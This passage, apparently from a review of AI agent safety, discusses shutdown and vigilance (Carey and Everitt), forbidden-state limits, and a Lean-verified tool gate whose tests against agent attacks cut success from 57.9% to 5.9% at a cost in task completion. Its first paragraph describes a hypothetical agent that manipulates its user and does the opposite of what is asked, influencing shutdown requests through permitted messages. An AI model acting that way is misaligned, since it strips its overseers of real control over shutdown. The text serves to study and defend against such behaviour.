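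Vigilance is much harder to enforce, because it depends on what the human knows and wants. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It works out the user's real preferences and shuts down whenever it should, but the user does not control it. If the user cared only about being obeyed, this agent would produce a worse outcome than shutting down would. A gate could stop the agent from ignoring a shutdown request, but not from using permitted messages to influence the request.

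Both vigilance and caution depend on the human's true values. Carey and Everitt note that a designer who could write these values down could tell the agent to pursue them, which would make instructions much less necessary. As partial substitutes, they suggest debates between AI advisers and explanations of an agent's plans, which may help people stay vigilant. They also suggest methods that favour small or reversible effects, which can promote caution without a full description of those values.

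### Guarantees for a few actions

These objections count against using forbidden states as a complete account of safety, but much less against using them to prevent a few specific, irreversible actions. A designer does not need to list every harmful state of the world to ensure that an agent never transfers more than a fixed amount, publishes a release during a freeze or sends anything after the user has revoked its access. Manheim and Homewood give examples of such limits in other fields. An infusion pump has permitted ranges for doses and flow rates, and an aircraft's automatic flight guidance has specified altitudes, speeds and weather conditions. The pump's limits can prevent some overdoses, although they cannot establish that a patient needs the drug.

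A designer can also restrict what the agent can do. If every action has to go through a short list of tools, the model needs to describe only the effects of those tools. For their customer-service tasks, Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules for 43 tools, which took 583 lines of Lean. Their gate refuses a call if no rule permits it or if required information is missing. The designer therefore has to specify what is allowed instead of trying to foresee everything that could go wrong.

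This can make an agent much less useful. Sankar and colleagues also tested the gate against attacks on agents in seven other applications, where it allowed the agents to read certain data but not to change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents completed only 12.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 53.1% without the gate. In the telecom application, where the ordinary tasks required no changes, the gate did not reduce completion. Some of the blocked calls used general tools such as a command line. A command can do almost anything on a computer, so the gate could not determine its effects and refused it.
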